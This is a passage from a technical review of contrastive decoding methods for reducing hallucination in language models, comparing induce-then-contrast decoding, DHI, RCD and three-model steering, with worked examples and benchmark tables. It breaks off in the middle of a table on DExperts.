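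The two runs can also differ in how likely they are to abstain. *Lost in Contrast* examined a vision-language method that subtracts the scores the model gives when it sees a noisy copy of the image. The method abstained three times in 21,816 answers about food photographs from nine models, but that count doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction, because the prompt never mentioned abstaining. Adding an instruction to abstain when unsure gave better evidence. The noisy image usually made the model lean further towards abstaining than the clear image did, so the subtraction penalised abstention. One model had failed to recognise beef carpaccio in ten attempts. The instruction moved it towards abstaining, but the subtraction made the wrong answer "Toast" score highest again. The proposed remedy omits the instruction from both runs used to calculate the difference and includes it only when producing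 the scores to which that difference is added.

In text, the effect could be the opposite. A model fine-tuned on invented answers learns never to decline, so subtracting its predictions would make "I don't know" more likely. That could raise the FActScore without correcting any facts. The subtraction also makes answers shorter if the hallucination-prone model learned from long ones, because that model gives the end-of-text token little probability.

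*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used such a reward on a larger scale, to improve a large model with a small one. It equates the difference in contrastive decoding with the implicit reward, and uses it to produce better training examples. The researchers contrasted a 3-billion-weight model after preference fine-tuning with the same model before it, then trained models of 7 and 8 billion weights on the resulting text. The average score on two tests in which a judge model compares answers rose from 35.2 to 52.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.5 to 41.6 for Llama-3-8B. TruthfulQA scores hardly moved, from 50.2 to 50.3 and from 46.8 to 46.9. The preference data had taught the small model to write answers that judges like, and the contrast seems to have passed on that quality but little truthfulness. This is indirect evidence about decoding, since the scores belong to models trained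 on contrastive text. Length does not explain the higher judge scores here, because the contrastive responses stayed about the same length as the strength of the contrast varied.

The same paper proves that a stronger contrast never lowers the average implicit reward at a given step, because the average rises with λ at a rate equal to the reward's variance, which can't be negative. The proof is correct for p × (p/q)^λ, but the paper's decoding rule is log p − (1 − c) log q, where c is the paper's coefficient. This corresponds to λ = (1 − c)/c at a temperature of 1/c. Since the higher temperature can lower the average reward, the proof doesn't cover sampling from that rule. The experiments used greedy decoding, which temperature doesn't affect, with strengths equivalent to λ = 1 and λ = 1.5.

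### One token at a time or the whole answer

So far the objective has covered a single token. A user cares about the whole answer, and choosing the best distribution at each step doesn't produce the best distribution over answers. Suppose the question is who invented the telephone, and the possible answers have two tokens each. Both models give "Thomas" 0.55 and "Alexander" 0.45. After "Thomas", both are certain of "Edison". After "Alexander", the base model gives "Bell" 0.6 and "Fleming" 0.4, while the hallucination-prone model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = 1 the invented numbers work out as follows:

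| Answer | Base model | Hallucination-prone model | Optimum over whole answers | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Edison | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Alexander Bell (true) | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.405 |
| Alexander Fleming | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.045 |

Both models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so the contrast changes nothing there, and greedy decoding picks "Thomas" and then "Edison". Over whole answers, "Alexander Bell" scores highest because the base model gives it three times the probability that the hallucination-prone model does. The token-by-token method normalises by dividing the scores at each step by their total. This total is 2.0 after "Alexander" (1.8 for "Bell" plus 0.2 for "Fleming") and 1 after "Thomas", so dividing by it discards the information that "Alexander" has a good continuation. On the objective with τ = 1, the base model scores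 0.17, the token-by-token method 0.31 and the optimum 0.37.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that for a simpler operation, raising probabilities to a power, the token-level and sequence-level distributions differ except in degenerate cases. They differ because the totals used to normalise the token probabilities depend on the text so far. Contrastive decoding reduces to this operation when the second model gives every token the same probability, so the result applies directly to that case.

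A method needs an estimate of what comes later to choose the first token well. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a separate scorer in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* to predict the final reward if the base model completed the text from each candidate token. In the example, that prediction is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5 = 0.38 for "Alexander" and zero for "Thomas". Multiplying 0.45 by exp(0.38) gives 0.66 for "Alexander", which is higher than the 0.55 for "Thomas", so greedy decoding with the scorer would choose "Alexander". Contrastive decoding has no such scorer and uses only the difference between the two models at the current token.

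It is unclear whether optimising over whole answers would make text more factual. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) found that token-by-token sampling approximated its whole-sequence target markedly worse than methods that corrected for the difference, and that closer approximations were associated with better task results. But it multiplied distributions, whereas contrastive decoding divides one distribution by another. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) argues that sharpening the distribution over whole answers can backfire. If the implicit reward partly measures style, optimising it more effectively would also push the text further towards that style.

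### Removing hallucinated text by subtracting probabilities

A different starting point leads to a different formula. Suppose the base model's text is a mixture: a share w comes from a hallucinating component with probabilities q, and the rest from a factual component with probabilities f. Then p = (1 − w) × f + w × q, and solving for the factual component gives

f = (p − w × q) / (1 − w)

This subtracts probabilities, whereas contrastive decoding subtracts log-probabilities.

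*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024) derives this kind of rule for image generators, which often use a "negative prompt" to avoid unwanted content. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an output came from the unwanted component is w × q/p. Removing that component means multiplying p by one minus this chance. The usual negative prompt instead divides p by a power of the chance, which gives p × (p/q)^λ again. We found no published version for text tokens, so we derived the token-level comparison below in the same way.

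With w = 0.5, the mixture formula gives "One" 0.65, "Two" 0.26 and "Three" 0.09 in the Derrick Rose example, close to the 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06 from contrastive decoding. Unlike contrastive decoding, the mixture needs no plausibility constraint to keep "Banana" down, because it raises that token's probability only from 0.001 to 0.002. The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies a token's base probability, before any renormalising for contrastive decoding.

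| q/p | Contrastive decoding, λ = 1 | Mixture, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the two models give a token similar probabilities (q/p near 1), the mixture formula reduces to log p + (w/(1 − w)) × (log p − log q), which matches contrastive decoding with strength λ = w/(1 − w). Using λ = 1 then corresponds to assuming that half of the base model's probability comes from hallucination, and λ = 0.5 to assuming a third. The two rules diverge as q/p moves away from 1. The mixture formula can at most double a token's probability when w = 0.5, and it can remove a token entirely, whereas contrastive decoding has no upper limit on the increase and never removes a token by itself.

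Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, measured how closely the two models agreed, using the log-ratio of their probabilities for the token that contrastive decoding ranked first. At 81 per cent of positions its absolute value was below 1.0, so the two probabilities differed by a factor of less than 2.7. Within that range, the rules can still differ considerably, and the second models were not trained to hallucinate.

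The share w also changes as the text grows. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and proves under its assumptions that a long enough prompt can make the ill-behaved one dominate. In the same way, each chosen token multiplies w by q/p. Starting from 0.5, w rises to 0.73 if the answer begins with "Two" and falls to 0.19 if it begins with "One". A fixed λ does not adjust for this change, but if a program updates w after each token, the mixture formula recovers the factual component over whole answers as well as single tokens.

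A mixture of good and bad outputs can also explain why greedy decoding picks rare errors. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, compared varied good outputs with bad outputs that take only ten forms. If a sentence has 20 good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable one only when bad examples exceed a third of the training data. If a paper has 2^100 good abstracts, bad examples need only make up about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. So a misconception with one standard wording could be more probable than any single wording of the truth, even if the model gives the truth more probability in total.

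But the mixture may not exist, because a model fine-tuned to hallucinate isn't necessarily a component of the base model. A component can't contribute more to a token's probability than the total, so w × q can't exceed p for any token. In the example, "Two" alone limits w to 0.69. The formula is also fragile where its correction is strongest. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) notes that in image generation, when the chance of unwanted content approaches one, small errors in estimating it have large effects on the correction, so programs have to cap the correction.

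### Contrastive decoding as extrapolation

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, explain the original large-minus-small method without any reward. If a token's logit rises from the small model to the large one, it would probably rise further in a larger model still. They proved that if logits change linearly with the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding gives the logits of a hypothetical model, up to a temperature. Converted to λ, its size is

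hypothetical size = large size × (large size / small size)^λ

For Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million weights, λ = 1 corresponds to a model with about 680 billion weights and λ = 0.5 to one with about 69 billion. On this account, the two models should come from the same family because otherwise the subtraction also extrapolates differences in their training data.

Linear extrapolation can also fail in a way that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high score, so extrapolation barely changes it. "Invertebrates" scores very low in the small model but much higher in the large one, so extrapolation puts it above "Bees", although many invertebrates don't fit the clues. The plausibility constraint helps only when the large model gives the rising token a low probability.

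Their alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, assumes that probabilities level off as models grow. It fits a curve to the probabilities from models of several sizes, and fine-tunes the small model so that subtracting it gives the curve's limit. They tested it on FactualityPrompts, a benchmark in which models continue sentences from Wikipedia. One measure is the share of named entities in the continuation that are missing from the relevant Wikipedia pages, so lower is better. Another, diversity, is the share of word pairs that are distinct. It matters because repetitive text has fewer chances for error.

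| Base model and method | Missing entities (%) | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, ordinary sampling | 43.3 | 29.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B, contrastive decoding | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B, asymptotic probability decoding | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| OPT-6.7B, ordinary sampling | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| OPT-6.7B, contrastive decoding | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| OPT-6.7B, asymptotic probability decoding | 32.3 | 37.0 |

Contrastive decoding increased diversity and reduced missing entities for Pythia, but for OPT it increased both. Chang and colleagues suggest that the straight-line assumption fits OPT less well. The curved version had fewer missing entities than contrastive decoding for both models, at similar diversity.

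A question-answering test gives more direct evidence for obvious blindness. On the science questions of QASC, contrastive decoding lowered Pythia's perplexity (which falls as the right answer becomes more probable) from 8.13 to 7.74. When the prompt also contained the relevant facts, making the answer obvious, contrastive decoding lowered perplexity only from 5.70 to 5.69, while the curved version lowered it to 5.02.

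Chang and colleagues suggest that the same account could apply to hallucination-prone models, with the amount of hallucinated training data replacing model size. On this view, the base model and its hallucinating copy are two points on a line, and the subtraction extrapolates towards a model trained on less hallucinated data than the base model. Two points can't show whether the line is straight, so testing this would require several copies, each trained on a different amount of hallucinated data.

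## Training a copy of the model to hallucinate

The text used to train the second model largely determines what contrastive decoding removes. Induce-then-contrast decoding trains a copy of the base model on false statements. The method should help most when the copy's errors resemble the base model's own, and later methods mostly try to make them more similar.

### How induce-then-contrast decoding works

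Zhang and colleagues make and use the copy in four steps:

1. They start from true text, such as "ACL 2024 will be held in Bangkok" (ACL is a research conference).
2. ChatGPT rewrites it as fluent but false text, here by changing the city to Singapore or the year to 2023.
3. They fine-tune a model to give the false text a high probability when it reads the matching question or instruction.
4. During decoding, they subtract the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities from the base model's.

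For TruthfulQA they used 10,000 false question-answer pairs from HaluEval, a public dataset that ChatGPT produced by the same kind of rewriting. They found no run of ten words in both HaluEval and TruthfulQA, so the copy did not simply memorise the test. For FActScore they gathered 3,500 true biographies from Wikipedia and had ChatGPT change every fact in each one (dates, occupations, relationships, places) except the person's identity.

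The fine-tuning is light, training low-rank adapters on the model's attention layers, which control how each token draws on earlier ones. Training on the 10,000 pairs takes five passes in batches of 256, or about 200 weight updates. Training on the biographies takes 15 passes in batches of 32, or about 1,600 updates, at one-fiftieth of the learning rate.

The fine-tuned model is not strictly a copy of the base model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which lacked that training. The two models therefore differ in conversational training as well as in exposure to false text, and the subtraction amplifies both differences.

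### The gains on TruthfulQA and FActScore

| Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With induce-then-contrast decoding |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 37.6 | 46.3 |
| MC2 | 54.6 | 69.1 |
| MC3 | 28.1 | 41.3 |
| FActScore | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| Share of prompts answered (%) | 37.5 | 36.1 |
| Facts per biography | 45.7 | 46.6 |

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, from December 2023, reports the same scores as the version published in 2025. The text of both versions gives the MC2 gain as 14.18 points, but subtracting the reported scores gives 14.48. The published version adds tests of general ability, where scores changed little. Accuracy went from 46.4 to 46.0 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and from 66.4 to 67.3 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions.

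The improvement is much smaller in free writing than in multiple choice. The average biography went from about 16.5 unsupported facts to 15.7. Refusals may explain part of this drop, because the contrast led the model to write about seven fewer biographies for the 500 people in the test. If only 30 per cent of the facts in those seven were supported, dropping them alone would raise the average share of supported facts from 63.8 to about 65.1 per cent. A comparison by GPT-4 gives some independent support for a real gain. Of 80 pairs of biographies, it judged the contrastive one more factual in 32 and less factual in 17, with 31 ties.

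In one biography, the base model wrote that the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov was born in 1904, and subtraction corrected the year to 1900. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign, so that decoding moved towards the copy, the text said that Chuikov studied quantum mechanics at the "University of Chuikov" and graduated in 2031. The base model would probably not have made those errors on its own. The copy seems to have learned to invent freely as well as to make plausible errors such as a wrong birth year, and only the plausible errors help correct the base model.

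In *Lower Layers Matter*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) repeated the method on three base models, with a copy trained on HaluEval. They also used FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the factual continuation of a passage. Each cell gives the score before and after subtraction.

| Base model | MC1 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | FACTOR, expert questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
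| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1 → 61.8 | 70.4 → 72.0 | 59.2 → 60.6 | 63.8 → 65.5 | 75.8 → 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 55.3 → 62.6 | 74.5 → 75.8 | 60.4 → 60.9 | 65.5 → 69.0 | 43.1 → 42.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.0 → 45.1 | 64.7 → 65.2 | 56.6 → 56.6 | 64.9 → 67.7 | 21.6 → 21.7 |

MC1 on TruthfulQA rose by 7 to 19 points, but FACTOR rose by at most 3.4. So the large gains on TruthfulQA reproduce on other models but carry over only partly to another test of factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the subtraction is too coarse and disturbs the base model's distribution. Their method adds two further differences between the same two models to the score, one from predictions at a lower layer and one from a prompt with an added instruction to attend to factual words. Compared with plain induce-then-contrast decoding, it raised MC1 further, to 64.5, 63.5 and 49.9 on the three models,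 and changed FACTOR by between −0.1 and 3.5 points.

### How much of the gain comes from the false text

Zhang and colleagues also subtracted other models from Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Model subtracted | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat with a prompt asking for false information | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B, without fine-tuning | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
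| A 1.3-billion-weight model fine-tuned on false answers | 43.0 | 65.6 | 38.2 |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on false answers | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

The misleading prompt barely changes MC1. The small model achieves more than half of the full gain and is cheaper to run. The pretrained model is the most informative comparison, because the difference that the full method uses splits exactly into two parts:

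log p(chat) − log p(copy) = [log p(chat) − log p(pretrained)] + [log p(pretrained) − log p(copy)]

The first bracket is the effect of Meta's conversational training and the second is the effect of the false answers. Subtracting the pretrained model uses only the first bracket and gives 4.2 of the 8.7 points gained on MC1 and 5.8 of the 14.5 gained on MC2. Nearly half of the MC1 improvement therefore needs no induced hallucination. Zhang and colleagues attribute this part to the chat model's training, which emphasised honesty. This is plausible, since the pretrained model scores only 28.7 on MC1. Fine-tuning the chat model on false answers would isolate the second bracket, but they did not report that test.

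The same 7B copy also helped larger base models, raising MC1 from 37.8 to 48.5 for the 13B chat model and from 37.7 to 51.0 for the 70B one. The first version suggests that the difference in size adds to the effect, but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that subtracting the ordinary 7B chat model lowered MC1 for both.

### When the copy makes different errors

A copy can hallucinate constantly and still be useless. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization*, worked out what the subtraction requires. For one true token and one wrong token, the true one comes out ahead only if

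copy's logit gap > ((1 + λ)/λ) × base model's logit gap

where each gap is the wrong token's logit minus the true token's. This is the margin calculation from the Derrick Rose example in general form. At λ = 1 the copy has to favour the error by more than twice the margin by which the base model does.

The condition has to hold for every wrong token that passes the plausibility constraint, because demoting one error can promote another. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a picture where the right word is "People" but the base model chooses "Table". Subtracting the model's scores for a noisy copy of the picture demotes "Table", but the output becomes "Fork".

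The next table illustrates this with the invented numbers from the Derrick Rose example. Copy A is the earlier copy. Copy B hallucinates just as much, but its most likely wrong answer is "Three". The last three columns use a total contrast strength of 1, after the constraint has removed "Banana".

| Token | Base model | Copy A | Copy B | Subtract A | Subtract B | Subtract both, λ = 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
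| Two | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| One (true) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Three | 0.119 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Subtracting copy B removes "Three", which the base model was unlikely to output anyway, and most of the freed probability goes to the false answer "Two". Copy B gives "Two" and "One" equal probability, so strengthening the contrast by raising λ would only increase the base model's bias toward "Two".

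Subtracting both copies puts "One" back on top. *CRoPS* (2026), a vision-language method, proposes this generalisation on the ground that one hallucinating model may not cover every source of hallucination:

score = (1 + sum of all λ's) × log p − sum of (each λ × that model's log q)

Every extra model costs another run at each token, and *CRoPS* warns that adding similar models brings only delay.

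### Task format, data size and real errors

HaluEval also contains false dialogues and false summaries, so Zhang and colleagues could vary the kind of error while keeping the amount of data at about 10,000 examples.

| Training data for the copy | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to questions | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| False dialogues | 46.2 | 64.8 | 37.2 |
| False summaries | 45.2 | 63.7 | 36.3 |

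Question-answer pairs work best, as expected for a question-answering test. The first version adds that an error in a summary contradicts the passage being summarised instead of facts about the world, which may be why summaries help least. The format makes little difference to MC1, though. Faithfulness errors in summaries raise it almost as much as factual errors in answers. This may be because the copy learns a general tendency to say false things, or because the gain comes from something else that all three copies share, such as their origin in the pretrained model.

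Within one format, scores improved as the number of question-answer pairs grew from 1,000 to 10,000, but mixing formats did not help. When Sheng, Hu and colleagues, whose own method is described below, pooled all 30,000 examples, MC1 was 41.7, lower than with any single format and no better than subtracting the untuned pretrained model.

ChatGPT wrote all these errors, and Llama-2 might never make them. To test real errors, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia. Human experts judged 294 of the answers to be hallucinated, and the team trained another copy on these answers.

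| Training data for the copy | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294 real errors | 39.2 | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| 1,000 synthetic errors | 39.1 | 57.6 | 30.7 |
| 10,000 synthetic errors | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| None (untuned pretrained model) | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |

The paper concludes that real errors may be more effective, since 294 of them did slightly better than 1,000 synthetic ones. The difference on MC1 is only one question out of 817, though it is larger on the other two scores. The bigger problem is in the last row, which comes from a different experiment in the same paper. Both small datasets gave lower scores than no fine-tuning. If these copies also started from the pretrained model, as the listed settings imply, a little fine-tuning made the subtraction less useful, possibly because a pretrained model first learns how to answer questions from a few question-answer pairs. That would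 bring it closer to the chat model before it has learned much about giving wrong answers.

The amount of training differed too. With the standard settings, 294 examples give about ten updates, 1,000 give about twenty and 10,000 give about two hundred. A fair test would train on the same number of real and synthetic errors for the same number of updates. Nobody in this line of work seems to have run that test for factual errors.

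Work on faithfulness is a little more informative. *CaPE* (2021) trained summarising models on the noisier part of real summary datasets to make them hallucinate more, and all of them did. It then subtracted the change in their weights instead of their scores. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) found that artificial examples, made by swapping the source text for one from a randomly chosen conversation, worked about as well as dialogue responses that people had marked as hallucinated. A mismatched source forces the model to say things the source doesn't support, so crude data can teach unfaithfulness. It is less clear that crude data can teach a model which wrong birth year another model is likely to give.

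Lyu and colleagues went furthest in training on the model's own errors. They argue that errors written by GPT or by people don't represent what a model would itself get wrong. They use image descriptions with human corrections, and take the wrong tokens from the model's own high-confidence predictions at the corrected positions. They train with the direct preference optimisation loss but reverse the preference, which raises the probability of several wrong tokens at once relative to the right one. An extra term directly raises the wrong tokens' logits relative to the right token's, because the preference loss alone sometimes left the right token's logit higher.

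On 500 images, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 50.0 to 41.4 per cent. Recall stayed level and the captions got longer, so the improvement did not come from describing less. Subtracting the predictions from a run on a noisy image lowered the share only to 48.6 per cent. In a separate ablation with a lower starting point, the share fell from 33.4 to 18.6 per cent with one wrong output per example, to 14.2 with several, and to 11.2 with the extra term. These results fit the argument that the copy has to cover all the likely errors, but they don't isolate the value of using the model's own errors, because the step from one wrong output to several changed both their number and their source. The test also concerns faithfulness to an image, and the copy learned from human corrections, which ordinary induce-then-contrast decoding doesn't have.

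### DHI: discouraging the right answer

Training the copy on false answers chosen in advance limits it to those kinds of errors. *DHI* ("diverse hallucination induction"; Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the copy on true sentences while discouraging it from producing the part that answers the question. The copy can then give any wrong answer, and the model's own tendencies determine which one.

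Their data again comes from HaluEval, but from its correct answers. GPT-4o expanded each answer into a full sentence, and the program recorded which tokens contained the answer. In "Derrick Rose won the award one time", for example, the answer token is "one", so the copy should learn to avoid "one" and learn the rest of the sentence normally. The expansion was necessary because many answers are only a word or two long, and training collapsed when every token in an example was one to avoid. Filtering out unsuitable items, such as "why" questions, left 9,196 sentences.

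The paper prints the loss as follows (with a for its α, which here denotes the plausibility constraint):

loss = − sum of log P over all tokens + (1 − a) × sum of log P over the answer tokens

After collecting terms, an ordinary token contributes −log P to the loss and an answer token contributes −a × log P. With a = 1 this is normal fine-tuning, and with a = 0 the answer tokens drop out. For any value in between, minimising the loss still makes the right answer more probable, but less strongly. The text instead describes a negative value for correct tokens, with a larger a pushing the copy further from them. That would need the opposite sign, so that an answer token contributes +a × log P. It would also explain the collapse, since the loss could then fall without limit as P approached zero. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the equation and the description.

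The reasoning behind the description is sound in an ideal case. Suppose training cuts the copy's probability for "One" from 0.40 to 0.15 and raises the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion, so that "Two" rises to 0.68 and "Three" to 0.17. Subtraction at λ = 1 then gives "One" 0.72, "Two" 0.23 and "Three" 0.06. The ratio between the two models' probabilities is the same for every wrong token, so the contrast can't replace one error with another, and even "Banana" gets no relative advantage over "Two". But to do this on questions it never saw in training, the copy must have learned to avoid right answers in general. It can do that only where it can tell which answer is right, which rules out facts that are missing from the model.

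The second change is to the attention mask, the table that determines which earlier tokens each position can use. Guo and colleagues alter it during training so that tokens after the answer can't use the answer tokens. In the example, "time" would otherwise depend partly on "one", which the training is disturbing. The aim is for the copy to get the answer wrong but write normally afterwards.

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FActScore | Prompts answered (%) | Facts per biography |
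|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 | 63.8 | 37.5 | 45.7 |
| Induce-then-contrast decoding, as listed in *DHI* | 40.5 | 69.7 | 41.3 | 66.3 | 36.1 | 46.6 |
| DHI | 41.9 | 72.6 | 45.0 | 68.1 | 41.2 | 49.9 |

The biography result is more encouraging. The score rose while the model answered more prompts and stated more facts, so refusals and brevity can't explain the gain. However, the FActScore figures for the other methods match those of Zhang and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests that Guo and colleagues copied them instead of running the methods side by side. The paper also describes training the copy for this test on 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had made false, the kind of data DHI is supposed not to need. It is therefore unclear whether the 1.8-point gain comes from the new loss.

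DHI's gain on TruthfulQA depends on which score for induce-then-contrast decoding it is compared with. DHI's MC1 is 1.4 points above the listed 40.5, but 4.4 below the 46.3 that Zhang and colleagues published. Removing the modified loss, the mask or the restriction to plausible tokens lowered MC1 by 0.7 to 1.4 points, or 6 to 11 questions.

The best value of a was 0.05, with an MC2 of 72.6. At a = 0, where by the paper's account nothing discourages the right answer, MC2 was still 68.7, compared with 54.6 for the base model alone. So 14.1 points of the 18.0-point gain came without the feature the method is named after. On MC1 the share was smaller, 1.9 of 4.3 points. Together with the result for the untuned pretrained model, this suggests that much of the improvement on TruthfulQA doesn't depend on which errors the copy has learned.

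### RCD: making the false answers harder to learn

In *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the false answers but change how the copy learns them. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the copy obvious errors and overfits it to the patterns of a small dataset. Their method, RCD, makes each training example harder.

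A model reads each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. At every training step, RCD computes the gradient g, which gives the direction in which changing the question's embeddings would most increase the log-probability of the false answer. It then moves the embeddings a short distance ε the opposite way:

r = −ε × g / (length of g)

The false answer is now harder to predict from the altered question x + r than from the original x. The copy trains on both, with equal weight:

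loss = ½ × [loss on (x, false answer) + loss on (x + r, false answer)]

These altered inputs are the "hard negative samples" of the title. Each keeps the same false answer, so they add no new false statements. RCD teaches the copy to give the same false answers more reliably when the question varies slightly, which could help it hallucinate on unfamiliar questions. Sheng and colleagues say the copy learns more diverse errors, but they infer this from the benchmark scores and don't measure diversity.

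| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Induce-then-contrast decoding | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 37.6 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 54.6 | 69.1 | 74.4 |
| TruthfulQA MC3 | 28.1 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| FACTOR, news | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.0 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| FACTOR, expert questions | 66.1 | 68.6 | 78.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 46.5 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 23.5 | 26.2 | 26.6 |

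The 78.8 on FACTOR's expert questions stands out among the results outside TruthfulQA, but that set has only 236 questions, so the lead over induce-then-contrast decoding is 24 questions. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge tests in which the model writes its own answers, both methods beat the base model by 3 to 5 points and differ from each other by less than half a point.

RCD's scores are also the best of several attempts. Sheng and colleagues trained copies on four selections of HaluEval data with three values of ε, and reported the best result for each benchmark. On TruthfulQA, the best copy was trained on false summaries, the format that helped induce-then-contrast decoding least. With question-answer pairs, RCD's MC1 was 43.1, below the 46.3 that induce-then-contrast decoding reached with the same pairs. The scores for induce-then-contrast decoding also use the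 best data format for each benchmark, but that method has no ε to choose, so they were picked from fewer attempts.

The direction of the change does matter. Replacing the computed direction with random noise cut MC1 to 38.3 and the Wikipedia score on FACTOR to 38.9. The base model scored 57.0 on that FACTOR test, so contrasting it with a randomly damaged copy evidently makes it less accurate.

When the model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, 47.7 per cent were both truthful and informative with RCD, compared with 41.2 per cent with induce-then-contrast decoding. (The paper calls these figures harmonic means of the truthfulness and informativeness scores, but they fit only the share of answers that were both.) The two methods declined to answer about equally often, so abstention doesn't explain the difference. The paper gives no figure for the base model, so we can't tell how much either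 method improved on it.

A useful copy has to favour wrong answers more than the base model does. For example, when asked when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland, a model may answer 1986 instead of 1995. After "19", the next token, "8" or "9", determines which year it gives. The copy trained with RCD gives "8" more probability than the base model does and "9" less, so subtracting the copy's predictions favours the right year. Sheng and colleagues say that induce-then-contrast decoding fails here because its copy is less confident in "9" and so penalises it too heavily. This contradicts the formula, in which a copy that gives "9" less probability penalises it less.

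A copy can also lose abilities unrelated to truthfulness. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) warns that a fitted negative model may lose ordinary language competence as it acquires the unwanted bias, in which case subtraction rewards a mixture of competence and freedom from the bias. Sheng and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The base model scored 47.2 per cent on MMLU and 54.8 on ARC-Challenge. RCD barely changed these scores, at 47.2 and 55.0, while induce-then-contrast decoding scored 46.7 and 49.8. Its five-point loss on ARC-Challenge's science questions conflicts with the slight gain on ARC that Zhang and colleagues reported, so it is unclear whether induce-then-contrast decoding is harmless outside hallucination tests.

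## Steering with a truthful model and a hallucination-prone model together

Subtracting a copy trained on false text also pushes the base model away from that text's length, format and subject matter. A third model, trained the same way on true text, can cancel this side effect.

### What the third model adds

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced this arrangement to make GPT-2's text less toxic. Applied to factuality, with p, t and q as a token's probabilities under the base, truthful and hallucination-prone models, the formula is

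score = log p + λ × (log t − log q)

To see what cancels, suppose both specialised models start from the base model. Fine-tuning changes a token's log-probability by c + s in the truthful model and by c + u in the hallucination-prone one. Here c is whatever both learned from their texts, such as a habit of giving short answers, and s and u are what each learned separately. Leaving out constants, the two possible differences are

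- two models: log p − log q = −c − u
- three models: log t − log q = s − u

The shared part c disappears only when the truthful model is present. In the invented example below, the base model sometimes starts an answer about Derrick Rose's awards with "He", as in "He won one". Both specialised models were trained on one-word answers, so they now almost never start with "He".

| Token | Base model | Truthful model | Hallucination-prone model | Two models, λ = 1 | Three models, λ = 1 |
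|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (true) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Two | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| He | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

With two models, the subtraction triples the probability of "He", which is unrelated to the number of awards. At λ = 2 it would become the most probable token. With three models, the ratio t/q for "He" is exactly 1, so its probability falls only because "One" gains. The habit cancels completely only if both specialised models learned it equally well, so their training texts should differ only in truthfulness.

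Liu and colleagues trained their pair on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They set λ = 2 and used GPT-2 Large to select plausible candidates, which the pair then reweighted. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and the text's perplexity under a larger model. Perplexity rises as text becomes less fluent.

| Method | Chance of toxic text | Perplexity |
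|---|---|---|
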